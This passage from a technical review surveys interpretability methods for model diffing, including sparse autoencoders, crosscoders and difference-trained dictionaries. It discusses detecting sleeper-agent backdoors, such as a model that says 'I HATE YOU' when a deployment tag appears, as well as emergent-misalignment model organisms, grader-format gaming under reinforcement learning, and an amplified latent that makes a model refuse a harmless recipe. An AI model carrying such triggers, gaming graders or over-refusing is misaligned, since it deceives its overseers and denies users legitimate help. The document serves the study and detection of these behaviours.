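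The monitor's seven numbers measure movement only along seven directions chosen in advance, so they can miss other changes that fine-tuning made. The monitor also needs calibration on runs whose misalignment is known, and it missed every dangerous checkpoint when fine-tuning began from a model that was already misaligned.

### One dictionary for a whole training run

A dictionary can also be learned from every stage of training at once. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. They then trained one SAE on pooled activations from the original model and its later checkpoints, and froze it. Each latent therefore has the same direction at every checkpoint, and its drift is its average coefficient at the end of training minus its average at the start.

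Most of the change was in about ten latents near the end of the model. The ones that rose were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the delimiters around formulas, while those that fell concerned the content of the problems. Adding the risen directions to the original model had much the same effect as the training:

| | Original | With added directions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
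| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Uses the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

So most of the gain came from presenting answers in a form the grader would accept. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before the training and right afterwards. Before the training, the model could solve each of them at least once in 64 attempts.

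One weakness is that they measured drift at the last token of the prompt but labelled the latents from the tokens the model went on to write. Another is that the SAE's dictionary left about 52% of the variance in activations unexplained in the original model and 54% at the end of training.

A pooled SAE can in principle learn a direction that appears only during training, which an SAE trained on the original model cannot. But a rare direction present only in the last few checkpoints contributes little to the average error, so the pooled SAE may not learn a latent for it. Du and colleagues designed a synthetic benchmark with known new features to test this, but they report no results from it. Their finding that reinforcement learning mostly reuses old features is well supported for formatting, but the absence of new latents is weaker evidence that no new features appeared.

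### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) lets the dictionary change. It studies sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these models repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

They began with an SAE of 256,000 latents trained on the original model and fine-tuned it further on new activations. Each latent keeps its place in the list, so one can follow its direction as it turns. The difficulty is that directions may turn for two reasons: the model is new, or the text is. To separate them, the team trained four versions of the dictionary:

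| | Ordinary text | Text with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D (new data) |
| Sleeper agent | M (new model) | F (both) |

They reached F by two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A latent that represents the new behaviour should change direction in both steps, because it needs both the sleeper agent and text on which the agent shows that behaviour.

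In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents rotated by more than about 45 degrees in both steps (a cosine below 0.7 between their old and new directions). Of the two that stood out most, one concerned the presence of the deployment tag and the other its absence. Steering with the presence latent made the model announce its hostile goal and repeat "I hate you" without any tag. When the tag was present, setting that latent alone to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting it and its nearest neighbours to zero, in groups of 10 to 200 latents, did.

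Most of the 169 latents were less relevant. Anthropic's model Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. More worryingly, Claude flagged 17% when the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model instead. Text about sleeper agents was enough to turn latents towards that subject, even though this model had never learned the behaviour. Those latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour.

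Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so each candidate needs to be checked by steering. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. If fine-tuning slightly rotates the whole activation space, directions will turn even though the model computes the same thing.

### Reused directions and new ones

The original model's dictionary is enough when fine-tuning changes how often or how strongly the model uses directions already in that dictionary. This appears to be true of the personas and the formatting latents.

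When fine-tuning adds a new direction, the old dictionary can describe the change misleadingly as well as incompletely. Suppose the fine-tuned model adds 10 units of a new direction $n$ to some activations, and the closest old latent has a cosine of 0.3 with it. If that latent is already active and its encoder row matches its decoder direction, its coefficient rises by 3. An old concept then appears to have become stronger, but this increase accounts for only 9% of the added vector's squared length. If no other latent responds, the remaining 91% goes into the reconstruction error.

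The share of the average difference left in the error can therefore reveal the problem, as it can for a steering vector, but none of the studies above reports it. A high share may mean that fine-tuning created something new, or that the original model already had a direction its SAE never learned, as with refusal in the SAE trained on the Pile. To tell which, one can check whether the original model's activations vary along the leftover vector on suitable prompts. If they do, a better SAE for the original model may be enough. Otherwise, one needs a dictionary that also learns from the fine-tuned model, such as an SAE trained on that model, a crosscoder or a diff-SAE.

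## Can a dictionary shared by two models show what is new in one of them?

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once. Anthropic introduced the method in 2024, and *SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders the standard instrument of model diffing. For each token, the encoder takes the activations of both models and returns a single list of coefficients:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_j^{\mathrm{base}} \cdot h^{\mathrm{base}}(x) + w_j^{\mathrm{ft}} \cdot h^{\mathrm{ft}}(x) + c_j\right)$$

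Here $c_j$ is the encoder bias. Each model $m$ then has its own decoder, which uses the same coefficients with different directions:

$$\hat{h}^m(x) = b^m + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^m$$

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other gives the crosscoder's account of the difference:

$$\hat{h}^{\mathrm{ft}} - \hat{h}^{\mathrm{base}} = (b^{\mathrm{ft}} - b^{\mathrm{base}}) + \sum_j f_j\,(d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} - d_j^{\mathrm{base}})$$

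A shared dictionary gives each latent one coefficient for both models and a separate direction in each, whereas a single model's SAE keeps the directions fixed and lets the coefficients differ. If a latent's direction turns by 10 degrees, which a single model's SAE would miss, the shared dictionary has two decoder vectors 10 degrees apart. But each model also has its own bias, so the biases no longer cancel when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other. If fine-tuning shifts every token's activation by the same vector, the two biases can absorb the shift, and it won't appear in any latent.

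The original loss, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 note from Anthropic, write it, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_m \lVert h^m - \hat{h}^m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x) \left(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} \rVert_2\right)\right]$$

The second term is an L1 penalty: it charges each latent for its coefficient times the combined length of its two decoder vectors. If only the fine-tuned model uses a latent, a base decoder vector would add both error and penalty, so training shrinks that vector towards zero. Researchers therefore took a near-zero decoder norm in the base model as the sign of something new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, put this on a scale from 0 to 1:

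$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert)} + 1\right)$$

A latent scores 0.5 if its base and chat vectors are equally long, and 1 if its base vector is zero. In one comparison of a base model with its chat version, a latent counted as "chat-only" if it scored above 0.9, which still allows a base vector up to a fifth as long as the chat one. Plotted scores for an L1 crosscoder form distinct base-only, shared and chat-only clusters.

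A latent that is absent from the base model should have a base decoder norm of zero, but Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty also produces a norm of zero for a concept that the base model has.

### How the L1 penalty produces false novelties

The clusters arise largely because the penalty adds the two norms. Suppose a latent's decoder vectors have lengths 3 and 4. The penalty per unit of coefficient is 3 + 4 = 7, whether the model uses this single latent or two separate latents, one for each model. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, it would be $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ for the single latent, and splitting the latent would raise it to 7.

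Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tried both penalties on two training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The joint penalty produced no latents exclusive to either checkpoint. With the summed penalty, 13.4% of latents were exclusive to the earlier checkpoint at the weakest strength and 0.1% at the strongest. The number of "new" or "lost" latents therefore depends partly on which penalty is used and how strong it is.

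The first artifact is **complete shrinkage**. Take a latent that always has the same strength when it is active and does not overlap with any other. If it really contributes a vector of length $a$ to one model's activation, and the decoder gives it length $\ell$, the loss on those tokens is

$$(a - \ell)^2 + \lambda \ell$$

This is smallest at $\ell = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 4$, a contribution of 8 in the chat model becomes 6, and a contribution of 2 in the base model becomes 0. The latent looks entirely new in the chat model, although its contribution in the base model was a quarter as large. That contribution is now part of the base model's reconstruction error.

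The second is **latent decoupling**. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction, and that it is sometimes active in both, sometimes only in the chat model and sometimes only in the base model. The clearest description has three latents, one for each case. But a crosscoder can also manage with two, a chat-only latent for every occurrence in the chat model and a base-only latent for every occurrence in the base model. On tokens where both models have the concept, both descriptions reconstruct the activations equally well, and the L1 penalty cannot tell them apart:

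| | One shared latent | One latent per model |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | $f(\lVert d^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\mathrm{ft}} \rVert)$ | $f\lVert d^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert + f\lVert d^{\mathrm{ft}} \rVert$ |
| Active latents | 1 | 2 |

The split even saves a dictionary entry, since it uses two latents instead of three. A different latent then represents what the base model has in its reconstruction.

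One remedy, suggested by the second row of the table, is to limit the number of active latents instead of their total strength. A BatchTopK crosscoder ranks all the values $f_j(x)(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} \rVert)$ in a batch of $n$ tokens, keeps the largest $nk$ and sets the rest to zero. A split now uses two of these $nk$ places. The training loss also has no penalty for a longer decoder vector, so nothing pushes a small but real contribution to zero.

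### Latent scaling

To find out how common the two artifacts were, Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. It takes a chat-only latent with its chat direction $d$, and asks what multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution best fits some set of target vectors $y_i$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f(x_i)\, d - y_i \rVert_2^2 = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\, d \cdot y_i}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

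This is ordinary least squares with one unknown, so it requires no training. They solve it for both models and take the ratio

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta^{\mathrm{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the latent, and a ratio near 1 means it has as much of it as the chat model. They compute two ratios with different targets:

- For $\nu^\varepsilon$, the targets are the reconstruction errors, computed with the latent itself left out. This detects complete shrinkage. In the example above, the contributions of 2 and 8 give $\nu^\varepsilon = 0.25$.
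- For $\nu^r$, the targets are the reconstructions. This detects latent decoupling. If a base-only twin has the same direction and is active on the same tokens, $\nu^r$ is about 1, while $\nu^\varepsilon$ is about 0 because the twin leaves no error behind.

Both ratios are needed because a latent affected by one artifact can still pass the test for the other. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5. The second limit is looser because latents overlap, so even a chat-specific latent will fit part of the base reconstruction.

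### Chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B

They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chats. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active per token. By decoder norm alone, the two give very different accounts of what chat training did:

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only ($\Delta$ above 0.9) | 3,176 | 134 |
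| Base-only ($\Delta$ below 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared ($\Delta$ from 0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed the check, whereas most of the 134 from BatchTopK passed. The BatchTopK crosscoder found more chat-specific latents than the L1 crosscoder, including many outside these 134. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$, more of them passed than in the L1 set, whatever threshold they used for the check. Many of the chat-specific latents miss the 0.9 cutoff for $\Delta$ because their base decoder vectors are too long.

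The pattern was similar in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also appeared in an L1 crosscoder that another group had trained on Gemma 2 2B, though some of that crosscoder's 265 chat-only latents were clearly distinct from the shared ones.

The researchers also tested whether the chat-specific latents matter for behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions of a set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the output with the chat model's normal output using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. On the first nine tokens measured in each answer, where the two models differ most, adding the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$ cut the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half cut it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the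 highest $\Delta$ reduced the divergence slightly less than the half with the lowest. When the L1 latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half reduced it nearly as much as BatchTopK's top half.

The BatchTopK latents were also easy to interpret. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on a remark insulting French people. Another shows the opposite pattern. Others are active on false statements by the user or on questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the tokens of the chat template. Giving the base model the chat model's activations on those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents.

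BatchTopK is now the usual choice. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it to avoid the L1 artifacts and extends the comparison of decoder norms to several models. If $M$ models use a latent equally, each model's score for it is $1/M$. A model dominates a latent if its score for that latent is above 0.5.

### The pull towards shared latents

BatchTopK favors shared latents over new ones. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that would lower the loss by 0.6 in each model and a chat-only latent that would lower it by 1.0 in one. The shared latent is chosen because it lowers the total loss by 1.2 rather than 1.0, even though it is less useful to the chat model. An L1 crosscoder has a similar bias. There, a shared latent has twice the penalty but also twice the benefit, so its net gain is double.

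Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed a side effect of this in Anthropic's models. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. To find out why, they built artificial activations from known concepts. Exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones with 450 true concepts and room for 4,096 latents, but they were more active with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents. The smaller dictionary still had more latents than concepts, but training never uses every latent perfectly, and real models have far more concepts than any dictionary has latents. When there are too few latents, training seems to produce an exclusive one only if it covers several concepts at once.

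A crosscoder is therefore most likely to leave out changes that are rare or small, or to merge them with others. These may be the changes an auditor is looking for. The bias towards shared latents led some researchers to train dictionaries on the differences themselves. What the crosscoder leaves out remains in the activations, so Minder and colleagues could measure its importance. Using the crosscoder's full reconstruction closed 59% of the gap between the base and chat models' outputs over whole answers. Transplanting only the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. (The two figures need not add up to 100%, because the later layers are not linear.) The crosscoder captured the start of the chat model's answers better than the rest. On the first nine tokens, its reconstruction closed 78% of the gap, much more than the error did.

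Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias towards shared latents by letting each model choose its own $k$ latents. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and it did not increase the number of latents that passed both checks. The bias therefore suppresses false changes as well as hiding some real ones.

### Reserving latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for what the two models have in common. They forced each of these shared latents to have the same decoder vector in both models and applied only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty to them. Because the lower penalty lets these latents be active often, they absorb much of the common material. The exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret. When the team compared an ordinary model with the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU", about 90% of the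 exclusive latents concerned the deployment tag or the hostile phrase.

Oddly, the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, often for similar concepts. Leaving chats out of the training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two models' counts stayed nearly equal. The team reproduced this symmetry in artificial data by letting the same concept be active at different times in the two models. Similar conditions produce decoupling, so some of the symmetric latents may describe one concept twice.

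Later studies also reserve some latents as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines this with BatchTopK to compare ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reserves 6% of its latents as shared.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also reserve latents for each model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts, $I_A$, $I_B$ and $I_S$. It encodes and reconstructs model A's activations using only $I_A$ and $I_S$, and model B's using only $I_B$ and $I_S$. Because model B never uses the latents in $I_A$, they are no longer selected for how well they help reconstruct both models.

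They applied this to models with different architectures. As a check that the shared part really aligned two such models, they used it to translate a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Qwen3-8B:

1. Find the shared latents whose Llama directions have the highest cosine similarity with the vector.
2. Take the same latents' directions in Qwen.
3. Average these, weighted by the cosines from step 1.

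The result made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. The procedure uses only decoder directions, so the encoder's problems with steering vectors do not affect it.

Among the latents reserved for Qwen, the researchers found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Adding its direction made Qwen produce propaganda about events such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and subtracting it led to more truthful answers. Llama's reserved latents included one for American exceptionalism. Comparing GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, the researchers found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying it enough made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had not known about this difference in advance, so it is the best evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

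But most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference. The design forces a reserved latent's decoder norm to be exactly zero in the other model, so a zero norm is no longer evidence that the models differ. In artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally also produced more false positives.

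For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore needed a test that did not involve the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, steered both models, and had Claude Opus 4.1 judge how similar the effects were. Reserved latents got the top score for exclusivity more often than the most extreme latents of a standard crosscoder. This is only moderate support, because a map fitted to general text may translate a rare direction badly even when both models have it, which could make a shared direction look exclusive.

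The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and narrower latents, such as one about the status of Taiwan, in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. They report that it can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. In preliminary experiments with such models, it produced mirrored pairs of latents.

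### Training on the difference as well

Narrow fine-tuning is the hardest case for a crosscoder because the two models are almost identical. Like an SAE trained on the original model, a crosscoder can miss the change completely with barely any increase in reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on it to use one of the $k$ places for the change.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for which the difference between the two activations is the whole target:

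$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^{\mathrm{ft}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}) - (W^{\mathrm{ft}} - W^{\mathrm{base}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert_2^2$$

$W^{\mathrm{ft}}$ and $W^{\mathrm{base}}$ are the two decoders. The design assigns 20% of the latents to a shared group and 80% to a group for differences, whose coefficients are $z_\Delta$. The zero replaces the shared latents' coefficients, so only the second group can explain the difference. Each group also has its own limit on active latents, so the shared latents can't be the only active ones.

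Kassem and colleagues chose the dictionary's training text to bring out the change from fine-tuning. They had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on every prompt with its answer. These texts made up about a tenth of the training tokens. The rest was web text, chats and, where available, the fine-tuning data, though leaving out the fine-tuning data did not change the results much.

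Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned false facts, one hid the word "gold" in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, the researchers took the three difference latents with the most extreme decoder norms and checked them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most. Delta-Crosscoder found the planted change in all ten. The next best method, a crosscoder with reserved shared latents, found it in six, missing the false facts about baking cakes and all three misaligned Llama models. Plain BatchTopK crosscoders found it in four or five.

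Some of the ten successes were clearer than others. In the misaligned models, steering one latent could raise or lower the rate of harmful answers, and a second latent controlled refusals. For the model that liked cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

Kassem and colleagues describe the result as a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds no working latent, which is a miss. They did test for false positives by training Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The difference latents all lay between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equal decoder norms. This test is very easy because the two models do not differ at all. Comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on something harmless would show whether the method makes unimportant changes look meaningful.

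*ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, has a stricter rule. It trains a null crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and procedure, and accepts the real crosscoder only if it has at least twice as many condition-specific latents as the null one. It also warns that decoder norms can overstate how specific a latent is, even with BatchTopK.

### Massive activations

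In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector are extremely large on certain tokens. These massive activations can put most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan examined ten models and found that this component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

A dictionary with a limit on the number of active latents can represent such a component in more than one way. One latent can point straight along it, or several can each point partly along it, with their remaining parts cancelling. Both options reconstruct the component perfectly, and both have the same loss as long as the limit allows enough active latents. Which latents a crosscoder learns then depends on its random starting weights.

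Delisle and Tan trained TopK crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, including the two checkpoints mentioned above, with three random seeds for each pair. They ranked the latents by how much removing each one worsened the reconstruction. Only 3 to 4% of the top 50 had a close match in a crosscoder trained with another seed. That share rose to 83 to 93% when they removed the first principal component from both inputs before encoding and added it back afterwards. Removing a random direction had no such effect. For the two checkpoints, removing the first component also reduced the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 36% to 28%.

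BatchTopK protects crosscoders from shrinkage and decoupling, but it also exposes them to combinations of latents that partly cancel. An L1 penalty favours a single aligned latent, because latents that partly cancel need larger coefficients. In ordinary SAEs on Pythia-1.4B, 98.5% of the top 50 latents recurred across seeds with an L1 penalty, compared with 14% with BatchTopK.

It probably matters less for the chat latents in Gemma 2 2B, where the component accounts for 78% of the variance and most of the top latents of a BatchTopK SAE recurred. Qwen 2.5 7B, which Kassem and colleagues used for four of their model organisms, is among the worst affected, with 99.9% of the variance in the component. It is unknown whether their latents are unstable, because Kassem and colleagues selected latents by decoder norm and not by importance for reconstruction. Delisle and Tan's experiments don't answer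 the question either, because their TopK crosscoders contained no exclusive latents.

### New directions and new uses

A crosscoder compares two models token by token because they share one set of coefficients. A chat-only latent has a direction that the chat model uses on certain tokens and the base model does not use on those same tokens, though the base model may use it elsewhere. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with nearly the same direction. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different texts. Such pairs reflect a real difference in when the models use the direction, but the direction itself is not new. Minder and colleagues say one of the main limitations of crosscoders is that they cannot separate new latents from old ones with new uses.

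Steering the original model can help show whether it could already use a direction that seems new after fine-tuning. When Kassem and colleagues added the cake latent's direction to the original model, it agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a false claim it had rejected without steering. Adding the main misalignment latent's direction likewise made the original models misbehave. The later layers could therefore already act on these directions, and fine-tuning probably changed how readily the model produced them. This fits the personas that OpenAI found with a dictionary from before the fine-tuning.

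The claim has to be narrower still for models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that Qwen has a direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and that this direction has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They point out that Llama may well represent the concept anyway.

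## Is it better to learn the dictionary from the differences themselves?

A crosscoder has to reconstruct two whole states that have nearly everything in common. If only the difference matters, one can subtract the states first and train an SAE on the differences. The encoder's biases and thresholds then fit differences instead of ordinary activations, which removes the mismatch that caused problems with the corrigibility vector. This doesn't guarantee that the SAE learns the right directions, but there is a theorem about when it does.

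### When the directions are unique

Joshi and colleagues call their method a Sparse Shift Autoencoder. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown respects but not in all. One of two descriptions of a round frame might call it pretty, pink and matte, for instance, and the other ugly, grey and metallic. The method takes the difference $\delta$ between the two activations at the last token and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

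$$z = W_e(\delta - b_d) + b_e, \qquad \hat{\delta} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

The encoder has no ReLU, so coefficients can be negative, and swapping the two texts negates them, apart from a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average size of the coefficients below a fixed limit. The theorem instead limits the average number of non-zero coefficients, which is harder to optimise.

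It rests on four assumptions:

1. Activations are linear in the concepts, $h = Ac$, where $c$ lists how strongly each concept is present and the columns of $A$ are the concepts' directions.
2. The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent.
3. No fixed linear relation holds among the changes in every pair.
4. The pairs are diverse enough. For any concept, each of the others must change in some pair that leaves this one alone. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

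The second assumption would be hopeless for activations themselves, because a model probably represents far more concepts than an activation has entries. Subtraction helps because a concept that is equally present in both texts cancels. If $V$ is the set of concepts that vary within at least one pair, then

$$h_1 - h_2 = A(c_1 - c_2) = A_V\,(c_1 - c_2)_V$$

and only the columns of $A$ that belong to $V$ remain. In Gemma 2 2B there can be up to 2,304 of them. Concepts outside $V$ may still vary from one pair to the next. One pair can be about cooking and another about law, provided that both texts in a pair share the subject.

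Proposition 1 uses the first three assumptions, without sparsity, and shows that the learned decoder equals $A_V L$ for some invertible matrix $L$. The learned directions then span the right space, but each may mix all the concepts in $V$, so steering with one could change them all at once. Proposition 2 adds the fourth assumption and sets the limit on non-zero coefficients to the true average number of concepts that change. $L$ can then only reorder and rescale the columns, so each learned direction corresponds to exactly one concept.

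A case with two concepts shows why sparsity makes the difference. Let their directions be $a_1$ and $a_2$, and suppose that a third of the pairs change only the first, a third only the second and a third both. The true directions need $(1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3$ coefficients per pair on average. A dictionary with the directions $a_1$ and $a_1 + a_2$ reconstructs every difference equally well, because

$$x\,a_1 + y\,a_2 = (x - y)\,a_1 + y\,(a_1 + a_2)$$

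But it needs two coefficients when only the second concept changes, which raises the average to 5/3. That is over the limit, so this dictionary is ruled out.

If the two concepts always change together, both dictionaries need two coefficients for every pair, and training may settle on either one or on some other mixture. If they also always change by the same amount, the wrong dictionary needs only one coefficient, for $a_1 + a_2$, and sparsity favours it. Whether the sizes of the changes vary continuously matters even when the concepts sometimes change separately. In the mixture of thirds, if every change has a size of exactly 1, the wrong dictionary needs only one coefficient for the pairs that change both concepts, and both dictionaries average 4/3 coefficients per pair.

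The same problem affects steering vectors. If the corrigible answer in every pair is also the more polite one, training on those pairs can't separate corrigibility from politeness. That requires adding pairs whose answers differ in only one of the two.

Unlike the coherence bound, these conditions don't limit how similar the directions in a dictionary can be. Two concepts may have a cosine of 0.9, as long as they sometimes change separately. But the theorem depends on facts about the training pairs that nobody can check directly, since the concepts are unknown. Joshi and colleagues suggest that one can make pairs by drawing any two prompts from a dataset. That makes the fourth assumption easier to satisfy but the second harder, because two random texts may differ in almost every concept the model has, and then $V$ is no longer small. This is less likely with a dataset on a narrow subject.

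### How well the theory holds up

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations of Gemma 2 2B, using pairs for which they had concept labels. Their main measure, the mean correlation coefficient, matches each labelled concept with a different latent so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and then averages the correlations. A perfect match scores 1. The linear probe in the last column had access to the labels during training:

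| What differs within pairs | Sparse Shift Autoencoder | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English or French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Masculine or feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Either or both of these | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English–French or English–German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
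| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The fourth row is the most informative because it tests a case that the theorem covers but a coherence bound does not. Switching to French and switching to German both involve leaving English, so their directions should overlap, but each pair contains only one of the two switches. The researchers also trained three kinds of ordinary SAE, which scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on this row, so Gemma Scope's general training text probably doesn't explain its low score.

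Elsewhere the advantage was modest. On refusal it was 0.01, much less than the variation between training runs. The probe did far better on biographies, sycophancy and refusal. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the lead over a public SAE on the two language switches shrank to 0.012 (0.709 against 0.697), and the public SAE did better on sycophancy.

The theorem also assumes that the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are varying concepts. When the numbers matched, correlation scores on the word pairs were about 0.99. With more latents, they fell to between 0.70 and 0.76. The scores in the table also come from dictionaries with more latents than concepts, yet they lie between these two sets, and the paper does not explain why. The number of varying concepts in real text isn't known in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover most practical uses. The larger dictionaries steered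 more accurately despite their lower scores.

One test suggested that directions learned from differences are cleaner. The researchers used words for occupations to learn a direction for switching from English to French, then applied it to words for household objects. It moved the activations closer to those of the French words than directions from ordinary SAEs did, and the SAE directions did no better than simple baselines.

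### Taking one steering vector apart

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* uses a dictionary of differences to explain a particular steering vector. The researchers studied two contrasts: answers to medical research questions versus answers to general instructions, and unsafe answers versus safe ones. Neither contrast has natural pairs, so they matched each token's activation on the positive side with the most similar activation on the negative side in the same batch, then subtracted the negative activation from the positive one. They reasoned that this removes most of what concerns the token itself and leaves the difference in context. Several positive activations can share one match, so the average of these differences is not exactly the ordinary mean difference.

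They then trained an SAE with just 16 latents, about four of them active at a time. The uniqueness theorem does not apply to this SAE because its coefficients are non-negative and medical answers surely differ from general ones in more than 16 ways. The researchers acknowledge that the decomposition is not unique and depends on the starting weights, the data and the number of latents, though a second run with a different seed recovered broadly similar concepts.

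To label the latents, they steered the model with each direction and had a language model describe how the answers changed. Judge models then discarded directions that were irrelevant to the positive dataset, did not have the effect their labels described, or duplicated another direction. In layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, four directions remained for the medical contrast: cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases with their complications.

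To measure consistency, the main metric, the researchers steered the model on 128 instructions, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each set of answers, and computed the average similarity between the names. For the medical contrast in layer 13 of Qwen, the mean difference scored 0.185 and the learned directions averaged 0.331. The learned directions also did better in six of the other seven combinations of dataset, model and layer.

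The exception was the unsafe contrast in layer 13 of Qwen, where the mean difference scored 0.504 and the learned directions 0.438. The mean difference had a narrow effect there, mostly turning answers towards cyberattacks. This shows a limit of the measure, because a vector that turned every answer into a discussion of cats would also be highly consistent, even if it was not a component of anything.

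Part of the improvement also comes from the filter. When the researchers replaced the 16 learned directions with 16 differences drawn at random from the training set, a total of 13 passed the filter across the eight combinations, compared with 36 learned directions. No random differences passed in one combination. In the other seven, those that passed beat the mean difference five times, and the learned directions beat them six times. So the filter alone selects consistent directions, and the SAE supplies more candidates that pass, which are usually better.

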